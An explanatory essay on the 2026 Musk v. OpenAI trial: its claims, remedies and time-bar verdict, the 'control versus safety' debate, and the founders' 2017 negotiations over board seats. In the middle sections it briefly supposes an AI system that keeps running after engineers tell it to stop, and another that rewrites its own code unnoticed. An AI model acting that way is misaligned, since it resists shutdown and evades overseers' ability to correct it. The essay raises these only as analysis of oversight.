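# Was Musk v. OpenAI about control of AGI or about safety? The commentary on the 2026 trial

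## The lawsuit, the trial and the verdict

In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, accused OpenAI and its leaders of turning a charity into a business and getting rich from it. Musk had founded OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, and several others. He sued the company, Altman and Brockman, as well as Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and which he accused of helping them. A federal court in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026, and it ended with a finding that Musk had sued too late.

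### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for everyone's benefit. AGI loosely means AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work, though researchers have not agreed on a definition or a test. Musk testified that he saw the need for such an organisation after talking to Google's co-founder Larry Page, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). Google led the field at the time, and Musk thought it was not alarmed enough about the risks.

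Most reports, including AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), put Musk's donations at $38 million, the figure his lawyer, Steven Molo, used in court. Others give about $45 million, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) traces to OpenAI. The difference matters little to the legal dispute, which was about whether the gifts came with conditions.

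Musk left the board in 2018. The founders had been discussing a for-profit arm that could raise more money than donors would give, but couldn't agree on who would run it. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's "chief futurist", remembered Musk giving other reasons at his farewell meeting with the staff, Local News Matters reported. By his account, Musk said Tesla planned to speed up its own AI work and would be competing for the same engineers. Musk was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against Google's DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own.

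The following year OpenAI's leaders created a for-profit subsidiary and capped its investors' returns. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Molo told the jury that the dispute centered on one of these deals, worth $10 billion, after which OpenAI "was no longer operating for the good of humanity as a whole". In 2023 Musk launched a competitor, xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI turned down his unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025.

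On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the restructuring that Musk wanted to undo, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had approved it. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. In a court filing of 10 April, OpenAI (2026) pointed to terms confirming that the nonprofit remained in control. Molo called that control nominal and told the jury that the foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial.

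### The claims that reached the jury

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then in federal court on 5 August. By November 2024 his complaint contained 26 claims, most of which did not reach trial. The most important claim was breach of charitable trust.

A charitable trust is a legal obligation to use donated assets for the charitable purpose for which the donor gave them. Much of the case therefore depended on whether Musk's gifts had created one. Fortune (2025) asked whether Musk struck a binding agreement with Altman and Brockman when he gave the money. Such an agreement would bar them from later using what the money had built for private profit, whereas a simple gift would leave them free to spend it on the mission as they thought best. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the case, refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial, partly because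 she considered this question "a toss-up" (order quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *The Trial of the Century*, 2026).

In early April 2026 four claims against OpenAI and its leaders remained: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that it would be unfair to keep), fraud and constructive fraud. The judge had earlier found enough evidence of possible fraud for a trial, but Musk then offered to drop the two fraud claims, saying this would streamline the case. She agreed on Friday 24 April, three days before jury selection. Musk probably gave up little, since he had by then stopped asking for compensatory damages, and the judge had ruled that he could not get punitive damages without them. The jury was left with breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and the claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach.

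### What Musk asked for

Musk's demands changed a good deal in the last months before the trial. In January 2026 he asked for money, and OpenAI's filing describes the plan as a payment of more than $100 billion from the OpenAI nonprofit to Musk himself. On 7 April Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, gave up any award for himself and set out five requests:

1. A permanent order holding OpenAI to what he called its founding commitments, namely "safety-first AI development", open research and the broad benefit of humanity. The court would keep the power to police future products and deals that touched on them.
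2. The removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company.
3. The surrender to the charity of the shares and other personal gains that the two men had made.
4. The return to the charity of all other gains from the for-profit business, including Microsoft's.
5. The unwinding of the restructuring, so that OpenAI would again operate as a nonprofit. Musk described this as the most fundamental of the five.

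OpenAI called the new list a "legal ambush" and part of a press campaign, but it also raised serious legal objections. The judge had already held that Musk had no standing, or legal right, to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, and seeking money for the nonprofit looked very much like doing so. Under California law, only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general may ask a court to remove a charity's director, and Musk was none of these. He had cited two cases in which courts removed a charity's directors, but OpenAI replied that the attorney general had brought both. Atkins (2026), in *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears*, reported on 17 April that the judge also questioned whether she had the authority to grant what Musk wanted.

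The new list is mixed evidence about Musk's motives. MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reported that he promised to take nothing for himself, for xAI or for any fund he controlled, which makes simple greed a poor explanation of the suit. But the remaining requests would have removed the leaders of xAI's main rival and taken apart its corporate structure, so a competitor could have wanted them as much as a disappointed donor would. The reference to safety was not new, since OpenAI's own filing quotes Musk's lawyers complaining in the earlier injunction dispute that the company was abandoning its mission as a "safety-first charitable organization".

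Reports of how much money was at stake vary widely. The best-documented estimate, $79 billion to $134 billion, comes from C. Paul Wazzan, the economist Musk hired as an expert witness. Wazzan multiplied the current value of OpenAI's for-profit business by the nonprofit's share, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's contributions. This gave $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI. He put Microsoft's part at $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion, and the two upper figures add up to about $134 billion.

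Other outlets reported higher figures. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) described a $150 billion lawsuit, and SiliconANGLE (2026) cited CNBC for a figure of up to $180 billion. The claim could exceed Wazzan's range because Musk had reserved the right to punitive damages on top of it in January, and in April he asked for "all ill-gotten gains" without naming a sum. Wazzan's total also rises with OpenAI's valuation, since his method starts from the company's current value. But $134 billion was still the figure attached to Wazzan's testimony on the last day of the trial, and it is the safest one to use.

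### Three weeks in Oakland

Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into two phases. In the first, on liability, a jury would hear the evidence and say whether the defendants had done what Musk alleged. In the second, the judge alone would decide the remedies. The jury was advisory, so the judge was free to reject its verdict, although she said she would very likely follow it. Advisory juries are rare in American courts.

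- **27 April:** The court picks nine jurors. "The reality is that people don't like him," the judge says of Musk, in a remark that appears in Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors 'Rose Up to the Plate,' Judge Seats Nine*. She adds that many people don't like Altman either.
- **28 April:** Both sides make their opening statements, and Musk begins the first of three days on the witness stand.
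- **12 May:** Molo questions Altman.
- **13 May:** Testimony on liability ends.
- **14 May:** The lawyers make their closing arguments.
- **18 May:** The jury starts deliberating in the morning, while the judge opens the remedies phase without it. About an hour into Wazzan's testimony the clerk interrupts to announce a verdict, as Schrager reported in the *Daily Journal*.

Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his money for one purpose and used what it built for another. OpenAI's lawyers often pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world. Musk's lawyer, Molo, answered that a bank robber can't defend himself by pointing to the money he left in the vault.

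OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that no document or testimony showed any restriction on Musk's gifts, and the defence called experts to support this. Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, traced Musk's donations and testified that all the money had gone to the nonprofit's mission. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, found that 92% of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. That figure shows that such subsidiaries are common among large charities, but not whether OpenAI's founders had promised Musk something stricter.

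The defendants also argued that Musk had waited too long to sue. He had made his donations, and OpenAI had spent them, years earlier. Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, may have unintentionally helped the defendants. He had said before the trial that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings, not the one in 2025, and an older alleged wrong made Musk's delay harder to explain.

### A verdict on timing

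A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a lawsuit, which here was two or three years, depending on the claim. devtake, a small technology site, lists the cutoff dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first two fall exactly three and two years before Musk filed his federal suit, and the third falls three years before the month of his expanded complaint. If Musk had known enough to sue before those dates, he had filed too late.

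Musk tried to show that he had not sued too late. He testified that he had realized the truth in three phases, the last beginning around 2022, and that he had held off because he believed Altman's reassurances. The Ringer (2026) found this unconvincing because old tweets, emails and term sheets suggested that he had felt betrayed years before. The jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that the suit was too late, and they rejected the claim against Microsoft on the same ground. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict at once, citing a "substantial amount of evidence" for it, and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

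People have read more into this verdict than the jurors decided. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told reporters there was "overwhelming" evidence that the suit was a competitor's contrivance. Perhaps there was, but the jurors made no such finding. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) first suggested that Musk's own past proposal for a for-profit OpenAI had swayed them. Its update a day later noted that they had answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether Altman and Brockman betrayed OpenAI's mission, or why Musk sued. The verdict shows only that Musk had enough information to sue years before he did, which is compatible with almost any motive for eventually suing.

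Musk made the same point heatedly, calling the outcome a "calendar technicality". He wrote on X that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that the two men had enriched themselves: "The only question is WHEN they did it!" He called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had given "a free license to loot charities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

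He also announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By early December 2026 no news of a filing or a ruling had appeared. The appeal may be hard to win, because whether he sued in time depended largely on what he knew and when, and appeals courts seldom disturb findings of fact. The use of an advisory jury complicates the appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such a jury lends an outcome legitimacy but that its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Musk's appeal is easy to confuse with one in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of taking its trade secrets. A different judge had dismissed that case twice, and xAI gave notice in July 2026 that it would appeal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants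 its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

With the question of motive still open, many observers argued for the control interpretation, which holds that the lawsuit was a contest over who would control AGI and was not driven by concern for safety. Savitt had offered the jury a version of this view on the first day of argument when, as Michigan Public reported, he said that Musk's co-founders had been unwilling in 2017 to give any single person "the keys of artificial intelligence".

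## What it means to say the case was "about control"

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel reportedly said that the case was "about control", which is the shortest statement of this view. It is easy to agree with, partly because "control" has several meanings. It can mean directors' control of a company, the authority to decide what a powerful AI system is used for, or engineers' ability to switch that system off. People used the word in all three senses during and after the trial, often without saying which they meant.

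### Goertzel's interest in the question

Goertzel has a stake in this debate, which he acknowledges in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*: "I have my own horse in the AGI race". He founded and runs SingularityNET, a marketplace launched in 2017 where developers offer AI services and algorithms without a central authority deciding who may take part. In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, he described the goal as a network "that nobody owns and controls". By "nobody" he seems to mean no single party, since he also wants thinking machines to be under the democratic control of a vast number of people. Public worry about Musk or Altman owning AGI makes an alternative like this look better.

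Goertzel also objects to government ownership. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, US senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, which would give the federal government voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. Miller (2026), in *Ben Goertzel Critiques Government Control of AI Companies*, reported Goertzel's reply on 2 June. Goertzel argued that giving AI to any single entity, whether a corporation or a government, could concentrate power dangerously and hold back useful applications. Miller overstates the plan by treating it as nationalisation, since private shareholders would keep half the stock. But a government with half the votes could still block a company's decisions, so Goertzel's worry doesn't depend on full ownership.

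*Avoiding AGI Catastrophe* contains a longer version of the argument. Goertzel lists seven conditions that he thinks will decide whether humanity gets through the arrival of AGI. One is "stewardship", which covers whether the people in charge want what is good for others and whether they understand the technology well enough to check it and act under pressure. A well-meaning steward who can't keep up, he writes, "fails just as badly as a selfish one". For Goertzel, then, who controls AGI is part of the question of safety. His other writing doesn't support quoting "about control" to show that safety was beside the point.

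Goertzel's criticism of concentrated power is more convincing than his proposal to prevent it with a blockchain network. He concedes that decentralisation is not automatically safe and that rich participants can distort an open network. A state might rebuild the network's advantages outside it, and a terrorist group might need only a much weaker system to design a deadly pathogen. He calls the capture of the network's governance an unsolved engineering problem.

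### Three senses of control and two kinds of safety

Corporate control is the power to decide what a company does, through shares, board seats or office. Control of AGI is the power to decide what an AGI system is used for and who benefits from it. Technical control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop the system itself. Sanders's article shows how easily the three can be confused. Sanders wants voting shares and board seats, asks who will "own and control that future", and fears that AI smarter than humans could "function independently".

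Controlling a company doesn't always mean controlling the AGI it develops. Goertzel points out that the organisation deploying a system decides what it is used for, whatever its developer intended. Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can also remove the developer's safeguards through further training. A defence ministry that buys a model might therefore have more control over its use than the developer's shareholders.

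The value of corporate control also depends on how quickly AI advances once it begins to improve itself. Goertzel argues that being first brings a commercial advantage if progress is gradual, but could mean "controlling the whole future" after a sudden leap. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified as an expert for Musk, leaned towards the second possibility. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that he told the court the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead. If Russell is right, a fight over who runs a leading AI company is close to a fight over control of AGI, but if rivals can catch up in a few months, it mostly concerns that one company.

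Safety also means different things to different people. Some worry about harm from AI systems through misuse, malfunction or loss of technical control. Others worry about concentration of power, the risk that a person or organisation uses AI to dominate everyone else. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders consider concentration of power the most urgent risk from AI.

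Musk has expressed both worries. He told the jury that superhuman AI might kill us all, but also that Google once had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with nobody to counterbalance it. Two months after the verdict, he spoke about Google's dominance again in an interview with the editor of *The Economist*. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that he said his effort to stop one company dominating AI may have had the opposite effect.

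Whether control and safety are separate subjects depends on which senses one puts together:

| | Harm from the systems | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate control | A separate question, though whoever runs the company decides how cautious it is | Overlaps if the company leads the field |
| Control of AGI | Overlaps, because whoever directs a system can misuse it | Nearly the same question |
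| Technical control | Largely the same question | A separate question, and success could increase the risk |

The bottom right cell reflects the possibility that solving the technical problem would make the political one worse. An AGI that always obeyed its owner would be more useful to a would-be dictator than one that sometimes refused.

"Control, not safety" is a real contrast when control means running a company and safety means preventing harm from its products. A chief executive can trade one for the other, for instance by releasing a model early to stay ahead of a rival. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) seems to draw a similar contrast when it describes the central fight as being over whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control.

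When the subject is AGI, the question of who controls it is also a question about safety. Fortune (2026) reported Altman's testimony that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. On this account, keeping AGI out of one person's hands was part of how OpenAI was supposed to be safe. Musk said he wanted the same thing, and each side accused the other's leader of seeking the control that both claimed to oppose. Russell went further and said that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. Someone who agrees with him and calls the lawsuit a contest for control may be raising a safety concern.

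### A cautious founder and a well-run company

A founder who believes that AGI could kill everyone and that his partners are careless might demand a majority of the shares so that he can overrule them. He would want corporate control for the sake of safety, so proof that he demanded it would not show that safety was a pretext.

Musk's testimony could support such a defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he compared AI much smarter than people to a very smart child. Once it has grown up "you can't control that child", he said, but you can instil values such as honesty and integrity. If people will eventually lose technical control, it matters a great deal who shapes the system beforehand. A founder who trusted only himself to shape it would have a reason to insist on running the company.

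A founder with sole control might be a danger to everyone else even if he has good intentions. He could be wrong, or he could change, and his partners would have no way to remove him. Altman's objection to one-person control therefore applies to him too.

The terms a founder will accept are better evidence of his motives than his demand for control. A founder worried only about careless partners should be willing to give up control once other safeguards exist, and should have thought about who would succeed him. Musk's lawyer Molo told jurors that Musk was to start with a majority of the for-profit subsidiary and that his share of control would shrink over time, according to Michigan Public's *As trial against OpenAI begins, Elon Musk seeks Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). Altman agreed that Musk had spoken of needing control only in the early days, but said Musk would not sign a contract to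 that effect. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that, in the same testimony, Altman recalled the co-founders asking what would happen to that control if Musk died, and Musk replying that he hadn't thought about it much but that perhaps he should pass it to his children.

If Altman's account is accurate, it counts against the picture of a cautious founder, because an heir is a strange safeguard for someone concerned with careful engineering. But Altman was a defendant summarizing a conversation from years earlier. Refusing to sign might also have been a bargaining position. The emails the founders exchanged in 2017 are a better guide than either man's memory.

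Now imagine a company that no one person dominates. It has independent directors, and a charity supervised by public officials owns a large stake. But its most advanced system sometimes carries on after engineers tell it to stop. This company has dealt with much of the worry about concentrated power without making its system safe. The directors could help by delaying a release or paying for more research, but changing the board would not itself make the system stop reliably.

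OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy defended the company's governance in her closing argument. KTVU's *Live updates* quotes her saying that two state attorneys general oversee the OpenAI Foundation as it spends its money to help AGI "turn out well for humanity". Even excellent oversight wouldn't show whether OpenAI can stop its own systems. Most of what Musk asked for had the same limitation, since it would have changed who ran OpenAI and who profited. Only his request for an order requiring "safety-first AI development" directly concerned the technology.

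Sanders ended up needing a different remedy for each problem. His plan for public ownership dealt with wealth and power, but owning half the shares in a company would be little use against a system that nobody could stop. By September he was saying that the heads of AI companies acknowledged "losing control" of their technology, and he called for an immediate pause in advanced development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported.

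Goertzel adds that controlling a system is different from being able to see what it is doing. A company might have a working off switch but fail to notice that its system was rewriting its own code, and so never use the switch. He thinks the big companies neglect this.

### The control interpretation as an argument

Supporters of the control interpretation rarely set it out in full. It runs roughly as follows:

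1. Musk sought control.
2. Safety was not what the court was deciding.
3. The conduct of Musk's own company, xAI, belies his stated concern about safety.
4. Therefore, control explains the lawsuit better than safety does.

Hardly anyone disputes that Musk once wanted corporate control of OpenAI. Brockman testified that Musk at first seemed open to Altman as chief executive, but eventually said that "people needed to know he was in charge". Another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, said that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Even by Molo's account, Musk would have had a majority at first. The two sides disagreed about how long his control would have lasted and what it was for.

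But all this happened years before the lawsuit, and none of Musk's final requests would have given him shares in OpenAI or a seat on its board. Connecting the old demand with the suit requires a further claim, that Musk expected to gain by weakening a competitor. Altman makes this claim, accusing Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI for the benefit of xAI. The accusation is plausible, given what Musk asked the court to do to OpenAI's leadership and structure, but his behaviour in 2017 isn't enough to establish it.

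The court's limits on the trial favour neither the control explanation nor the safety one. SecurityWeek reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." According to Drew's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*, she barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI because the question was whether the defendants had breached a charitable trust. But she wasn't deciding who should control AGI either. A plaintiff has to turn a grievance into a claim that a court can hear, and a donor who was terrified of AI might well have brought the same claim as one who wanted to beat OpenAI.

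That makes xAI important evidence. In her closing argument, Eddy pointed out that Musk had launched it as a for-profit company. This makes his objection to OpenAI's profits look selective, but it is weaker evidence about his concern for safety, because a for-profit company can be careful. Musk's decision to start xAI is also ambiguous. He had helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and starting another company as a counterweight to OpenAI would fit the same fear of concentrated power, but it would also fit a desire to win. How xAI has built and released its chatbot, Grok, is better evidence, because a person who is seriously worried about harm from AI should behave differently from one who isn't.

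The conclusion is only that control explains the case better than safety does, so control need not be the whole explanation. Money or resentment could also have played a part, and OpenAI dismissed the suit as both sour grapes and an attempt to undercut its growth. But if "safety" includes preventing the concentration of power, then a suit to keep AGI out of Altman's hands would be about both control and safety, and it would make little sense to ask which explains it better.

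The argument is strongest when it makes the narrower claim that Musk objected to Altman having power over AGI but would not have objected to having it himself. OpenAI argued roughly this at trial. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) summarised the company's position as being that Musk had no objection to a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to be in charge of it. Evidence that Musk rejected arrangements that would have restrained everyone, himself included, would support the claim, while evidence that he accepted limits on his own power, or pressed for precautions that would have slowed his own companies, would weaken it.

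"About" is also ambiguous. It can refer to Musk's motive for suing or to what was at stake in the case, and people can agree on one while disagreeing on the other. Someone who sues out of spite can still bring an important issue to court. What was at stake depends on what would have changed if Musk had won. OpenAI might have lost its leaders and its corporate structure, and SecurityWeek noted that a win for Musk could have derailed its planned initial public offering. In that sense the case was plainly about corporate control. It was also about control of AGI if OpenAI had a good chance of building AGI first and keeping its lead.

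Motive is harder to establish because it depends on what Musk wanted and believed. While he was testifying, Axios suggested that the debate over his motives could be key to the outcome. But the jurors decided the case on the filing deadline and did not rule on his motives, so the argument for the control interpretation has to rest on evidence about Musk himself, starting with his negotiations with the other founders.

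## What the 2017 negotiations show about Musk's aims

Most of the 2017 bargaining happened in writing. The founders argued over shares and board seats by email, Brockman kept a diary, and Shivon Zilis, an adviser who acted as Musk's go-between, wrote down what each side told her. None of them was writing for a jury, but the opposing sides later chose many of the passages that have been quoted. OpenAI posted emails that helped its case on its website, and Musk's lawyers quoted parts of the diary that helped theirs in their filings. Zilis wasn't neutral either, because she is the mother of four of Musk's children, as Ruwitch (2026) noted in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*.

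### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk testified that he asked Larry Page of Google what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as the AI survived. When Musk called that insane, he said, Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about machines. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk told the jury OpenAI exists because of this insult. He had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and answered "an open-source nonprofit".

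The account of the quarrel comes from Musk's own testimony, but emails from the time confirm his fear of Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes many of them. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later, in a note to an aide about a reporter's question, he wrote that AI's power should be spread widely and that no single company or person should control it. "That is why we created OpenAI," he added.

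Musk was worried about concentrated power long before he sued OpenAI, but he was less worried when a small group that included him would hold it. In June 2015 he replied "Agree on all" when Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use it whenever the right use wasn't obvious.

### Why donations were not enough

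Musk had doubts about OpenAI's nonprofit form from the start. In November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. In a December 2016 email, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the nonprofit might have been a mistake because people at OpenAI felt less urgency than those at DeepMind. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the email among the exhibits.

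In June 2017, Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, explained to Musk why computing had become a larger expense, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published. A large computing cluster had once been useful mainly for running many experiments side by side, so a university could compete with Google by choosing its experiments well. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, and a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive.

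In July Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. The hardware would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run over the following year. He expected costs to grow exponentially after that, though he thought AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk, the largest donor, gave about $16 million in 2017, far less than AGI would require even if Sutskever's estimate was much too high.

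The founders quickly agreed on the remedy. Brockman told Zilis on 13 July that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and called it "another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at the video game Dota 2, played one-on-one. That night Musk wrote that the win was "the triggering event" for the next step.

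At trial Musk said he could have accepted a modest profit-making arm "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog", Quartz (2026) reported. His lawyers had also quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. The longer notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) show that this quotation comes from a September 2017 call on which he was discussing how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company. He did say that the nonprofit should survive "in some form" and that OpenAI must not lose the "moral high ground". But Musk knew the company expected to need billions of dollars, and a company that size was never going to be a modest arm. He had already accepted that there would be a for-profit company, and his quarrel with the others in 2017 was over who would run it.

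### What Musk asked for

*How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Zilis counted more than 20 variations on the plan, so the phrase "Musk's proposal" is a little misleading. Brockman testified that the other founders first suggested equal shares, with perhaps more for anyone who put in cash.

Altman gave the highest figure, telling the jury that Musk had early on asked for 90% of the equity and that the demand later softened but "always was a majority", CTV News reported. Only Altman's testimony supports the 90% figure, but documents support the rest of his account. On 4 September, Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%.

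That month Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, sent him a proposed ownership table that gave Musk 51.20%, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. The rest, about 16%, included shares for employees. Birchall described this as the division that Sutskever and Brockman were proposing. However hard Musk had pushed them, two of the founders who later objected to his control had been willing to propose that he own a majority.

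One reason for such a split is commercial, since Musk expected to supply most of the money. Altman accepted on the stand that Musk was offering a great deal of it and that Musk's name was valuable. He objected that the split gave too little credit to the work of Brockman and Sutskever, Bloomberg Government reported. OpenAI gives another reason, saying Musk told the others on a call that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. This is one side's recollection, although a line in Brockman's diary that November about Musk "not going to give up on mars" suggests the subject did come up.

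Board seats mattered more than shares. Brockman and Zilis had discussed an arrangement in which Musk would always have three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger, and in which "all the power rests with the board". One of them asked what power a percentage of the shares would then carry. Sutskever later suggested three seats for Musk and one for each of the other founders, so they could outvote him only if someone else joined the board.

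Musk replied on 13 September that he should have four board seats to the other founders' three. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He pictured a board of 12 people, or more likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called the least he would be comfortable with. He thought that if everyone they had invited onto the board opposed the founders, "we should probably lose".

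This document supports Musk's case better than any other, and OpenAI has summarized it in different ways. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that he had wanted "initial board control". In its timeline that December, the company wrote that he had demanded "absolute control". The earlier wording is closer to what Musk wrote.

Musk also wanted to be chief executive. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle* reports that when his lawyer asked about this at trial, Musk recalled a discussion about sharing the chairmanship with Altman but said he didn't remember who was to be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever had complained to him in September 2017 about his wanting the title.

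### How long his control would have lasted

Musk's defence is that his majority would have been temporary. He testified that his stake would have shrunk as OpenAI took on more investors, just as his share of Tesla has fallen from a majority to about 15%. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports this testimony and OpenAI's reply that nothing assured the others he would ever give up his majority on the board. Both points can be true, because new investment dilutes an owner's stake but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of board seats he controls.

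Take an invented founder who owns 60% of a company. The company raises money three times, and each time it issues new shares that make up 15% of the enlarged total. If the founder buys none of them, every round leaves him with 85% of the share he had before. His 60% becomes 51%, then 43%, then 37%. What happens to his power depends on the rules for choosing directors:

| Rounds of funding | The founder's shares | Directors, if he may always appoint most of the board | Directors, if he has four seats and each round adds one for a new investor |
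|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| One | 51% | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Two | 43% | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three | 37% | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

A founder with a permanent right to appoint most of the directors still runs the company after selling most of it, but one with a fixed number of seats loses his majority as soon as the board grows.

In his email, Musk asked for a fixed number of board seats, four, and expected each major new investor to bring another director. Two additions would have put his appointees in a minority, which could have happened within a year or two. His shareholding would have fallen below half even sooner, since a single round like those above would have cut it from the 51.20% in Birchall's table to 43.5%. This evidence suggests that Musk did not invent the idea of dilution for the jury.

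But Musk also wanted a rule that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, six would have had to agree. This protected the other founders, since Musk could not have packed the board without at least two of them. But the six would also have had to include at least three of Musk's four directors, so if his appointees did as he wished, he could have kept the board at seven and put off giving up his majority for as long as he liked.

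The Tesla comparison doesn't help him much either, because Musk still runs Tesla and it would take eight rounds of the size in the table to bring a 51.20% stake below 15%.

The other founders had anticipated this problem. In August, Zilis reported to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad" agreement that nobody would have absolute control of AGI. They did not object to Musk being in charge at first, but they wanted a guarantee that power over the company would be spread out after the first two or three years, whatever happened to them personally. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to start their own company.

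That reply somewhat supports Altman's testimony that Musk refused to sign anything limiting his control to the early days. It doesn't prove that the refusal was final, because Musk was negotiating again within days, and by mid-September he was describing a board that could outvote him. He seems to have been willing to say that his control would end but not to accept a binding date.

### The email of 20 September

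Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting, but while considering their "final commitment" they realized, by their own account, that they had made a mistake. On 20 September 2017 they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the planned structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but that the negotiation had shown them how much absolute control mattered to him. As an example, they cited his insistence on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job.

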